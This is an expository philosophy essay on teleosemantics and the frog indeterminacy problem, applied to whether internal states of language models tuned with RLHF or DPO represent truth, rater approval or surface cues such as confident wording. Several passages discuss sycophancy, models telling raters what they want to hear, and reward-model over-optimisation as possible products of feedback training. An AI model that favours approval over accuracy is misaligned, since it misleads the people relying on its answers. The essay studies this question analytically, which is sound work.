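# Functional indeterminacy and distal content in language models trained on human feedback

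## What are the frog problem and training on human feedback?

Functional indeterminacy is a problem for teleosemantics, a family of theories about the mind. These theories hold that what an internal state is about depends on what the state is for, which in turn depends on a history of selection. But the same history can fit several accounts of what a state is for. For more than thirty years, philosophers have debated the example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. The signal in its brain might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small, dark and moving is nearby. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar question. Their developers train them partly on human judgements of which answers are better, so their internal states also have a history of something like selection.

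### Content and error

In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. On a bright, freezing day, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false because the two beliefs have different contents, even though the weather is the same for both. A state misrepresents when it occurs and its content does not hold. This can happen even when nothing has broken down, as when healthy eyes make mistakes in poor light.

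It is hard for a theory of mental content to allow for misrepresentation. On a crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and forms a belief that cats usually cause. Joan seems to have made a mistake. But because foxes are now among the belief's causes, its content on this theory is "a cat or a small fox", so the belief is true. The same reasoning would turn any other apparent error into a true belief. A workable theory needs some standard for separating the causes that determine a state's content from those that don't.

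### What a thing is for

Biology has a standard of roughly this kind. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the selected-effects account (also known as the etiological theory), the difference is historical. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by making noise. A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect for which selection produced or retained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this the dominant view of functions.

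Because function depends on past selection, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which makes it a defective heart rather than just a lump of muscle. This standard is the descriptive distinction between working and failing that biologists use every day, and it carries no moral "ought". Some versions of the account count only recent selection, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. Several defenders of the account also allow that learning within a lifetime, and not only natural selection, can establish functions. Otherwise the account would be of little use for language models, which acquire their dispositions in training.

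One rival to the selected-effects account is the systemic theory, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the activity of the larger system under study, regardless of its history. Defenders of selected effects reply that the systemic theory does not adequately explain malfunction, the concept that a theory of error would take from a theory of function.

The core claim of teleosemantics is that the standards of correctness for a state derive from standards of function. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) sets out a basic version with two conditions. A state has the content *p* if, first, its history requires it to occur only when *p*, meaning that occurring when *p* is part of why its ancestors persisted. Second, the requirement must pair each member of the state's family with its own condition. This second condition excludes background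 factors from the content. For example, a frog needs oxygen to snap successfully, but it needs oxygen equally whether it snaps left or right, so oxygen is not part of the content of the signal for either snap.

### The frog

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, reported that a frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one, and will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving. In their main experiment, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to slide objects over the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. They found four groups of fibres, each responding to a different feature of the scene.

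One group of fibres, the convexity detectors, fired when a small dark object moved into view, but not when the lighting changed or a long straight edge passed by. They did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass before the eye. They fired strongly when the team moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the team fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". That nickname implies an answer to the later dispute, but the recordings don't settle it, since much of the firing was in response to plain black disks. Later experimenters have made use of the frog's lack of discrimination. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* describes work that measured the faintest light in which toads can see by watching them snap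 at dummy prey.

Philosophers simplify the physiology by supposing that the frog has a single inner state, R. Something small, dark and moving crossing the frog's field of view causes R, and R sets off the tongue. Bergman gives the usual three candidates for R's content: that there is a small dark moving thing at a certain place, that there is a fly there, or that there is food there.

Suppose the frog snaps at a passing BB gun pellet. If R is about small dark moving things, R is correct, and the frog was just unlucky that the pellet wasn't food. If R is about flies or about food, R is mistaken. Telling those two contents apart requires other cases, such as an edible beetle.

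| What the frog snaps at | Content: small dark moving thing | Content: fly | Content: food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wholesome fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A pellet | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| A small edible beetle | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A fly too poisonous to be food | correct | correct | mistaken |
| The experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Frogs with certain brain injuries really do try to catch hands, and even their own limbs, so even the least demanding of the three contents allows for some error.

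The frog's history helps only partly in choosing among the columns. Pellets may have triggered R now and then, but catching them never helped a frog, so R is not about pellets as such. The history is much less help in choosing among the three serious candidates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point by supposing that in the frog's environment all flies are small, dark and moving and nothing else is. Every snap that benefited an ancestor was then a response to both a fly and a small dark moving thing, so the record of benefits fits both descriptions equally well.

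Fodor's supposition is unrealistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but the difficulty remains without it because selection favours whole chains of effects. Karen Neander, one of the main theorists in this debate, gave the example of a changed form of haemoglobin that spread through a population of antelopes. It raised their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. All of these effects helped the new haemoglobin spread, so each has some claim to be its function. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch flies, which fed it.

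Neander calls the two ends of such a chain low content and high content. Low content specifies the detectable features that trigger the state, which for the frog is "small dark moving thing". High content specifies the condition under which acting on the state benefits the frog, which is "food". "Fly" falls in between. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's way of comparing them. Given that R has occurred, low content is more likely to be true, because almost everything that triggers R is small, dark and moving. High content is true less often, but the frog gains more when it is. A theorist who wants to maximise accuracy will therefore choose low content, while one who wants to maximise the value of being right will choose high content. The basic version of teleosemantics gives no reason to prefer either.

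A second pair of terms, proximal and distal, describes where causes sit in the chain leading to R. Light bounces off the fly and forms a pattern on the retina, which then leads to R. The retinal pattern is proximal, meaning near R in this chain, and the fly is distal, meaning further away. The distality problem is to explain why R is about the distal object and not the light or the retinal pattern, given that the frog detects the object only through them. This problem is separate from the choice between low and high content, because "small dark moving thing" is a low content but refers to something as distal as the fly.

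The last pair of terms, producer and consumer, refers to two parts of the frog. The producer is the visual system, which generates R, and the consumer is the motor mechanism that responds to R by shooting out the tongue. Much of the disagreement about what R represents comes from which part a theory emphasizes. Ruth Millikan emphasizes what the consumer needs to succeed and concludes that R represents food, while Neander emphasizes what the producer responds to and concludes that R represents small dark moving things.

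### How preference tuning works

A language model is first trained to predict text. It reads a passage as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then produces stray fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

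Preference tuning is the part of that further training in which the model learns from judgements about which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Before preference tuning, the developers train the model to imitate good sample answers, so that it responds to questions at all.

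The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the best one. Developers ask for comparisons because scores on a scale tend to be inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. From here on, "approval" means a rater's favourable judgement of an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

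Human judgement is too slow and too expensive to supply a verdict on every answer that training requires, so the developers next fit a reward model, a second language model that predicts the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

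The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, about 88 per cent. Developers fit the model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out. If the winner's reward is two points higher than the loser's, the penalty for that pair is about 0.13. If the loser's reward is two points higher, the penalty is about 2.13, and the fitting procedure shifts the parameters to reduce the loser's lead.

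Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the predicted choices. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave those choices unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *r* represents how well an answer does with raters compared with the alternatives. As Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model is trained on human approval, not on a measurement of how good the answer is. In their formal statement, a rater's feedback depends on the rater, the examples the rater sees, and random noise. The truth of an answer can affect the feedback only through what the rater knows or checks.

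In the final step the language model itself changes. It produces answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily such movement counts. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from, and a language model that strays too far can find strange texts that score well for bad reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token to limit this kind of over-optimisation.

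The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely before tuning, their rewards differ by one point, and β is 0.5, then the higher-reward answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The starting model supplies a variety of answers, and reward determines which become common. Real training only approximates this solution, but it resembles selection clearly enough to make the frog relevant.

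Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for models whose parameters anyone can download.

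Preference tuning is no longer the only training after pretraining. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where answers can be checked. A training history of checked answers ties reward to truth far more closely than a history of rater approval does. But most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, and raters' choices still shape much of how the model responds to those requests.

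### States inside the model

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms these vectors, called activations, in stages before making a prediction. Here, a state is a pattern of activation, or a direction in the space of possible activations, that affects the output. For example, when the activation lies far along a certain direction, the model may become more likely to begin its answer with "yes".

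Raters see only the texts they choose between. Tuning then changes the model's parameters, and the activation patterns that help produce well-rewarded answers persist or grow stronger. The frog's state R arose in a similarly indirect way, since selection favoured frogs that ate and R helped them eat. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning can in this way give a model's states functions that concern the world outside the text.

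A model might have a state that arises when it processes a claim and that pushes its answer towards endorsing the claim. The state may represent that the claim is true, that a rater would approve of the endorsement, or that the text has some surface feature that tends to go with approval, such as length or confident wording. When a claim is true, welcome to the rater and well put, all three conditions hold, just as the candidate conditions for the frog all hold when the passing object is a fly. A false claim that raters believe corresponds to the pellet, since the state is mistaken if its content is truth and correct if its content is approval. Such cases also arise in practice and are called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

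The comparison extends a debate about animals to language models trained on human feedback, which most of its participants never discussed, and it is an open question whether their theories still hold there. The theories need to be tested on whether the function of a state shaped by human feedback is to track the truth, approval, or surface cues.

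## Why might feedback make a state track the truth, and what else fits the same history?

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case that feedback makes a state track the truth. They ask whether anything inside a language model is about the world when the model has only dealt with text. On their view, a state is about some part of the world if it carries information about that part and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. They published the argument in February 2026, after reworking a preprint that had circulated since 2023.

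### The argument from post-training

They consider the condition on information fairly easy to meet. What people write about dogs, elections or uranium depends on what those things are like, so text carries information about them, and a model trained on text can absorb some of it. The model's connection to these things is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it are still about uranium.

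The condition on function is harder to meet, because a language model's most obvious function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on which token comes next, not on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function. An ultimate function is a broader goal that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing an actual state of affairs, and whether it succeeds can depend on how the world is.

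Post-training is the work that developers do on a model after pretraining, and it includes preference tuning. The argument from post-training holds that this work can supply world-involving functions. It has four steps:

1. Training is a form of selection. It strengthens internal states that help the model produce favoured outputs and weakens states that don't.
2. When raters prefer accurate answers, preference tuning strengthens states because they help the model to be accurate.
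3. States give this help by carrying information about the parts of the world that the answers describe.
4. A state that persists because it carried certain information has the function of carrying it. This is the selected-effects account of function, applied to information.

If all four steps hold, some of the model's states represent parts of the world, and they misrepresent when they occur but the world is not the way they represent it.

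A deliberately simple example supports the second step. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that already follows instructions but has had no special training in accuracy. Judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood each contains. Developers then apply DPO, which trains the model directly on ranked pairs.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the two answers are Canberra and Sydney. The judge ranks Canberra first, and DPO raises its probability relative to Sydney. Tuning strengthens a state that carries information about which city is the capital, because that state favours Canberra. A state that tracks only which city is mentioned most often with Australia would probably favour Sydney, so tuning would weaken it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, over thousands of such pairs, the model acquires a standard of success that depends on whether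 text matches the world, and not on linguistic patterns alone.

They don't claim that the tuned model must be reliable, since a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track facts. They limit the claim to subjects where accuracy affects the raters' preferences. They add that other common criteria in preference tuning, such as helpfulness, also involve the world, because an answer is helpful only if it advances what the user is trying to do. More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can produce states with world-involving functions in narrow domains such as board games.

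Grindrod (2024) objects that preference tuning is too marginal to make the difference between a model with meaningful states and one without, because pretraining produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote this paper and reply that impressive abilities are irrelevant to whether a model's states are meaningful. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could do remarkable things without having any such states. In their view, meaning depends on whether training sets up the right relation between a state and the world, and a small amount of training can do that.

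They accept a strange consequence of this reliance on history. If an untrained model started out, by chance, with exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one, it would give the same answers to every question. But on their view none of its states would be about anything, because none would have a function. The argument therefore depends entirely on what the training history contains.

Williams (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* The paper starts from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that a system succeeds when it brings about the kind of outcome that stabilised its behaviour in the past. Pretraining does nothing to discourage a false continuation of a passage if that continuation is the most likely one. Williams argues that RLHF, by contrast, discourages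 inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. The appropriateness of answers, which includes their truth, "played a historical causal role (via a human-mediated training algorithm)" in giving the model its present dispositions.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw". It fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because people still write "Warsaw".

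A third account commits to less about what training selects for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that the function of a configuration of weights (the model's parameters) depends on its role in minimising the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. They think representing the world can be an efficient way to do this, but they also say that models are trained first to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear", with no direct pressure to represent the truth. On their account, the function of a feedback-shaped state depends on what the loss measures, which in preference tuning is agreement with raters' choices.

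### Whether training is selection

All three accounts treat training as selection or as something close enough to it. In natural selection, organisms vary, and some leave more offspring than others. Training a language model instead alters a single set of parameters slightly at each step.

The philosopher of biology Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection that doesn't require copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would count differential retention as selection, where some items last and others don't because of differences in what they do. His main example is the brain, where some connections between neurons persist at the expense of others although no connection reproduces. Preference tuning seems to fit this description. The DPO loss depends on how far tuning has raised the winning answer's probability relative to the loser's, so a state that doubles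 the probability of both answers leaves the loss unchanged, while a state that doubles only the winner's probability lowers it.

One can still object that selection needs variants to choose among. RLHF has them, since the model writes several answers to a prompt and the better-scoring ones become more common. This looks much like an animal learning by trial and error. DPO, the method in the toy case, fits less well. Developers can run it on pairs of answers collected in advance, which another model may have written. If so, the model being trained never tries either answer. Training strengthens its states because a calculation shows which adjustment would favour the preferred answer, not because those states once led to success. A strict reading of "the effect for which it persisted" might exclude such cases.

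Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related difference: mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction of lower loss. They set it aside because both processes are forms of optimisation, and both make sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about randomness, since a trait can exist because of what it does whether or not the change that introduced it was random. But the reply supports only the claim that there is a goal, and describing that goal as "lower loss" specifies very little about it.

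Another difficulty is that training preserves weights, while Goldstein and Levinstein take activations to be about the world, and an activation lasts only as long as the model is processing a particular text. Ruth Millikan's work on animals suggests a way to connect the two. The mechanisms in an octopus's skin have the function of producing camouflage, and a pattern they produce gets a function from them even if no octopus has worn that pattern before. If her idea extends to language models, an activation could get its function from the weights that produce it.

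The human role in training raises a further difficulty. Teleosemantics is supposed to explain how anything comes to be about anything, so the functions it relies on can't depend on states that already have content. But the functions that feedback gives a model depend on judges' beliefs, which already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that they don't offer models as a case of content arising from nothing. In their terms, a model's states are non-basic representations. These states owe their content partly to people, much as a pupil's thoughts about uranium do, but they have that content whether or not anyone interprets them.

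Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the human role in training defeats the argument from post-training. He says teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that natural selection shaped for feeding and fleeing. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks of it. Selection in language models favours language that people find acceptable, and its connection with the world depends on the raters. This is a weak argument that the models' states are about nothing. People also get most of their knowledge from others, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such dependence bears on how a state gets its content, not on whether it has any. But Cojocariu does identify a weakness in the argument from post-training. If the connection with the world runs through the raters' judgements, a state might have the function of tracking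 those judgements rather than the world.

### From fact to weight change

In the toy case, the DPO algorithm receives only a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the judge preferred. The fact that Canberra is the capital affects the weights only through a chain of causes. It shaped the maps and schoolbooks that led the judge to believe it, so the judge approved of the Canberra answer and ranked it first, and the ranking determined the direction in which DPO moved the weights. RLHF adds another link, a reward model that is fitted to the rankings and scores new answers that no judge reads.

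Now suppose the judge believes that Sydney is the capital. She still ranks by truthfulness alone, in the only way anyone can, which is by what she takes to be true. The Sydney answer wins, and DPO changes the weights exactly as it would if Sydney really were the capital. Once the texts and the ranking are fixed, the truth makes no further difference:

P(weight change | texts, ranking, fact) = P(weight change | texts, ranking)

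Truth helps to explain which states persisted, since well-informed judges approved of answers because they were true. Similarly, catching flies is part of the reason frogs have the detector, although nutrients have the same effect once they are in the blood, whether or not they came from a fly. But the judges' approval also helps to explain which states persisted. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that because judges rank by truthfulness, training selects states for tracking the truth. The same premise supports the conclusion that training selects states for tracking what the judges take to be true. Because they regard worries about the determinacy of content as misguided, they don't argue against this alternative. In a later summary of the paper, they allow that models may track features that matter for reward and don't match human concepts.

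During training, a chain leads from the fact to the weight change. Each time the model answers, a separate chain leads from the text of the prompt to the state in question, and then to the answer. The candidates for the state's content are at different places on these two chains.

| Candidate content | Place on the chain from prompt to answer | Place on the chain from fact to weight change |
|---|---|---|
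| The claim is true | None; the fact is linked to the state only through text the model learned from, or a prompt that reports it | At the start |
| A rater believes the claim | None | Between fact and approval |
| A rater would approve of endorsing the claim | After the answer, if anyone rates it | Between belief and ranking |
| The reward model would score the answer highly | After the answer, during RLHF | Just before the weight change, in RLHF |
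| The prompt has a certain wording | Before the state | None of its own, though the rater reads the prompt |
| The answer has a surface cue, such as confident wording | After the state, which helps to produce the cue | Joins at approval, bypassing the fact |

It is easy to confuse surface features that cause the state, such as the wording of a prompt, with those that the state causes, such as the confident tone of an answer. A confident tone can win approval whether or not the claim is true. The toy case rules out this influence by stipulating that its judges care only about truthfulness, but it can't rule out the influence of the judges' beliefs.

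### Three kinds of indeterminacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which a history of selection can fail to determine what a state represents. Philosophers described them with animals in mind, but each has a counterpart in training on human feedback.

The simplest kind of indeterminacy arises when two properties always occur together, as they do in Fodor's supposition about the flies. For the toy case to have the same structure, the judges would have to be infallible. They would then prefer an answer exactly when it was the more truthful one, so the rankings would fit truth and approval equally well. This is awkward for the argument from post-training, because the better the judges are, the harder it is to tell from the rankings whether the states' function is to track truth or approval. Williams's story about Poland, which Williams uses to separate truth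 from likely wording, can separate truth from approval just as well. Suppose that raters who haven't heard that Poland's capital has moved to Kraków take part in a new round of tuning. They approve of "Warsaw", so a state that leads the model to endorse that answer is mistaken if its content is truth and correct if its content is approval.

Real raters make mistakes, so they fairly often reject true answers or approve false ones. This doesn't remove the indeterminacy. Neander illustrated the difficulty with antelopes' haemoglobin, which spread because of a chain of helpful effects. In feedback training, a state helps the model to give a true answer, the answer agrees with what the rater believes, the rater approves, the reward goes up, and training strengthens the state. Each step contributed to the state's persistence. The steps can all contribute without occurring together every time, just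 as reaching high ground could help the antelopes without every one of them finding good grass there.

The main weakness in Williams's claim as a defence of truth is that appropriateness and approval both played a causal role in the history of a tuned model, so having such a role can't single out one content. Approval even has the stronger position in one respect, because every reinforcement in the toy case came through approval and only some came through truth. The antelopes reached the pasture by way of the extra oxygen, but a state can win approval without truth, by producing a false answer that the rater believes or one that merely sounds authoritative.

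The remaining difficulty is distality. In the frog's case, the question is why R is about the fly and not the pattern on the retina. A language model's state responds to the prompt, so the nearest candidates for what it is about are facts about words. A state that arises when the model processes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might be about the city, or about the sentence's resemblance to sentences that people often write. The beliefs of everyone who wrote about the city also lie between it and the model's state, so "people generally believe this" is a nearer candidate than "this is true".

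The choice between truth and approval as the content of a state is not a choice between distal and proximal content. "Proximal" and "distal" describe places among the causes of a state. A frog, for example, detects a fly by means of the pattern on its retina. A rater's approval of an answer comes after the state that helped to produce the answer, and in ordinary use it usually doesn't come at all, so the model can't detect the truth by means of it. Earlier approvals did help to shape the weights, but the candidate content concerns approval of this answer, not of past ones. Approval is nearer than truth to the end of the chain from fact to weight change, but this doesn't make it a proximal cause of the state.

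A rule that favours distant causes over near ones could therefore explain why a state is about Canberra rather than the word "Canberra" or what writers believe. It would not settle whether the state tracks truth or approval, because it only compares causes. A fact may be a cause of the state, through traces it left in the text the model learned from, but approval is partly an effect of the state.

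## Can the record of rewards decide between truth, approval and surface cues?

Preference tuning produces a record of the model's answers and the reward each one received. If a state's function is the effect for which training retained it, this record is the obvious place to look for that function. Fodor argued that an animal's corresponding record, its history of meals and offspring, can't determine what its states are about.

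### Fodor's argument

Fodor set out the argument in *A Theory of Content* (1990), supposing that the flies and the moving black dots in the frog's surroundings are the same objects. Selection depends on how many flies the frog swallows, and that number is the same whether they are described as flies or as moving black dots. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, quotes Fodor's summary that Darwin cares how many flies you eat, "but not what description you eat them under".

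Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, later restated this as a point about the difference between "select" and "select for". If the flies are black dots, anyone who selects a mechanism that catches flies also selects one that catches black dots. "Select for" is stricter, because a process might select for catching flies and not for catching black dots, even where these are the same objects. Similarly, a person can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. A theory of content therefore needs facts about what selection was for, and in Fodor's view natural selection doesn't supply them. The difference would depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, for instance in a pond where most black dots were pellets. Fodor could think of only two things that might settle such questions, a mind that selects with a purpose or laws about which traits win,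 and he argued that natural selection has neither.

The argument can also be made arithmetically, without needing the two properties to coincide. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez describes a creature called Democritus, who has a detector that comes on whenever something orange and round is nearby. When it comes on, he eats the thing. Suppose he meets 100 such things, of which 80 are peaches worth one unit of fitness each and 20 are other things worth nothing. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it has 80 hits worth 1 each and 20 false alarms worth 0. If it is a detector of orange round things, it has 100 hits worth 0.8 on average. The total is 80 either way. Martínez shows that the equality holds in general, because both descriptions cover the same meals and only classify them differently.

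### Selection of and selection for

Fodor then concluded that the theory of natural selection itself was flawed. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that Fodor had overlooked that "selection for" is a causal notion. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection *for* the trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

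Sober illustrated the distinction in 1984 with his son's toy, in a passage that *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, and each disc has smaller holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and balls of the same size have the same colour. After a good shake, the smallest balls, which are black, lie at the bottom. We can correctly say that the toy selected the small balls or that it selected the black ones. But it selected *for* smallness alone, because only a ball's size determines whether it fits through a hole.

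Size and colour coincide perfectly in the toy, yet there is a fact about which one caused the sorting. Fodor accepted this about a similar device, arguing that the device's structure settles the question. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature shouldn't settle such questions too.

A later paper, *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010), explains how biologists can find out which trait is the cause. An experimenter could muffle a heart's thumping without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal. The same method can show whether the whisky or the ice makes people tipsy. The experiment reveals a causal difference that exists whether or not anyone tests for it, so it doesn't matter that natural selection, unlike the experimenter, has no mind.

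Sober's test is a good answer to the problem of coinciding properties because it rules out properties that have no causal role, such as the colour of the balls. It helps less with the frog. The detector fired because the fly was small, dark and moving, and the catch benefited the frog because the fly was nutritious. Both properties caused the frog's success, so both pass the test. Neither Fodor nor Sober was writing about language models, but the test also applies to preference tuning, where it requires a closer look at what causes the weights to change.

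### What the training rule receives

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model by a rule called the policy gradient. Write π(answer | prompt) for the probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt, and *r* for the reward that the answer earns. The rule moves the parameters in the direction of

average of *r* · ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where the average runs over answers that the model itself produces. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the log-probability of that answer fastest. If an answer earns a reward of 1, it pulls the parameters in its own direction, and if it earns 0 it exerts no pull.

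The formula follows from the model's expected reward, which is the sum of π · *r* over all possible answers. Changing the parameters changes π but not the reward for any given answer, so the slope of the expected reward is the sum of *r* · ∇π. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average above.

Take the question about Australia's capital again, and suppose that the model can answer only "Canberra", with probability *p*, or "Sydney", with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose also that one parameter, the log-odds of "Canberra", controls the choice. The slope is then

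*p*(1 − *p*) · (*r*(Canberra) − *r*(Sydney))

If *p* is 0.4, the slope is 0.24 when the rater approves only of "Canberra", which raises the parameter, and −0.24 when the rater approves only of "Sydney", which lowers it. As with DPO, the truth can affect the result only through the rater's choice.

Algorithms used in practice usually subtract a typical reward from *r*, so that training makes below-average answers less likely, and they penalise movement away from the starting model. These refinements use only the rewards and the model's own probabilities, so the truth of an answer can still affect training only through its reward.

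Truth does influence the model earlier, through pretraining. The direction ∇ log π depends on the states that pretraining built, and some of those states carry information about which city is the capital.

### A thousand questions

Suppose developers tune a model on 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Raters approve the true answer to 900 questions and the false answer to the other 100. Exactly one answer in each pair is worded confidently, and raters approve the confident answer in 800 pairs. The model earns one point for an approved answer and nothing for a rejected one.

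| What the model does | Points with these raters | Points with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 900 | 1,000 |
| Always gives the approved answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always gives the confident answer | 800 | 700 to 900 |
| Guesses | about 500 | about 500 |

With perfect raters, giving the confident answer earns a point whenever that answer is true. The confident answer is true in 700 pairs if all 100 of the first raters' mistakes were approvals of a false confident answer, and in 900 if none were.

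All three habits earn much more reward than guessing, so a model that starts near chance can gain from any of them. Following approval earns the most reward, but it had to, because approval is what gets rewarded, just as no habit could give a frog more offspring than always doing whatever produces the most offspring.

Martínez's arithmetic shows that raters' mistakes don't make the totals favour approval as the content. Suppose a state led the model to the true answer on all 1,000 questions but earned only 900 points, because raters rejected 100 of those answers. If the state's function is to track truth, it succeeded 1,000 times and earned an average of 0.9 points per success. If its function is to track approval, it succeeded 900 times at one point each and failed 100 times for no points. The total is 900 either way. The 1,000 points in the table belong to a different habit, one that would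 have given other answers to 100 of the questions. That habit would have earned more, but this doesn't settle what the function of the state that earned 900 points was.

If raters are perfect, following truth and following approval both earn 1,000 points, so the training rule cannot favour either. Rosenberg describes a similar situation in genetics. Two genes that sit side by side on a chromosome are inherited together, even if only one of them is useful, and selection can favour one over the other only after the chromosome breaks between them. A rater's mistake plays the same role in preference tuning as the break, because it produces a question on which following truth and following approval have different results.

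Confident wording needs Sober's test because the figure of 800 fits two explanations. Raters may approve answers partly because they sound sure. Or they may ignore the tone, and confident wording may go with approval only because writers who know the answer tend to sound sure. Counting which answers won can't distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter could do so by adding a hedge such as "I think" to an approved answer and showing it to similar raters. If approval falls, the wording is a cause of reward, and there was selection for it. If approval stays the same, the wording only accompanied whatever raters rewarded, as the black colour of the small balls accompanied their size.

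### Does approval screen off truth?

There is a more direct argument for approval. One factor screens off another when, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the outcome. The 1,000 questions have 2,000 possible answers between them:

| | Approved (1 point each) | Rejected (0 points each) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 900 | 100 |
| False answers | 100 | 900 |

An answer earns a point if and only if it is approved, whether it is true or false. Once we know whether an answer was approved, knowing whether it is true therefore tells us nothing more about its reward, as in the Canberra case once the ranking was fixed.

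Approval still makes a difference to reward when truth is held fixed. Among the true answers, 900 earned a point and 100 did not, and approval accounts for the whole difference. Approval therefore screens truth off from reward, but not the reverse. On this argument, training selected for approval, and truth was a by-product because approved answers are usually true.

The same reasoning applies to approval. In RLHF a reward model scores the answers, and once its score is fixed, whether a human rater would have approved makes no further difference. The score therefore screens off approval. The change in the weights then screens off the score, because the score affects the model's later behavior only through the weights. If screening off determined content, every feedback-shaped state would be about the reward score, or about changes in the model's own weights. Likewise, every state in the frog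 would be about nutrients in its blood, or about copies of its genes. Because this rule gives all the frog's states the same content, it can't explain why one is about flies and another about mates.

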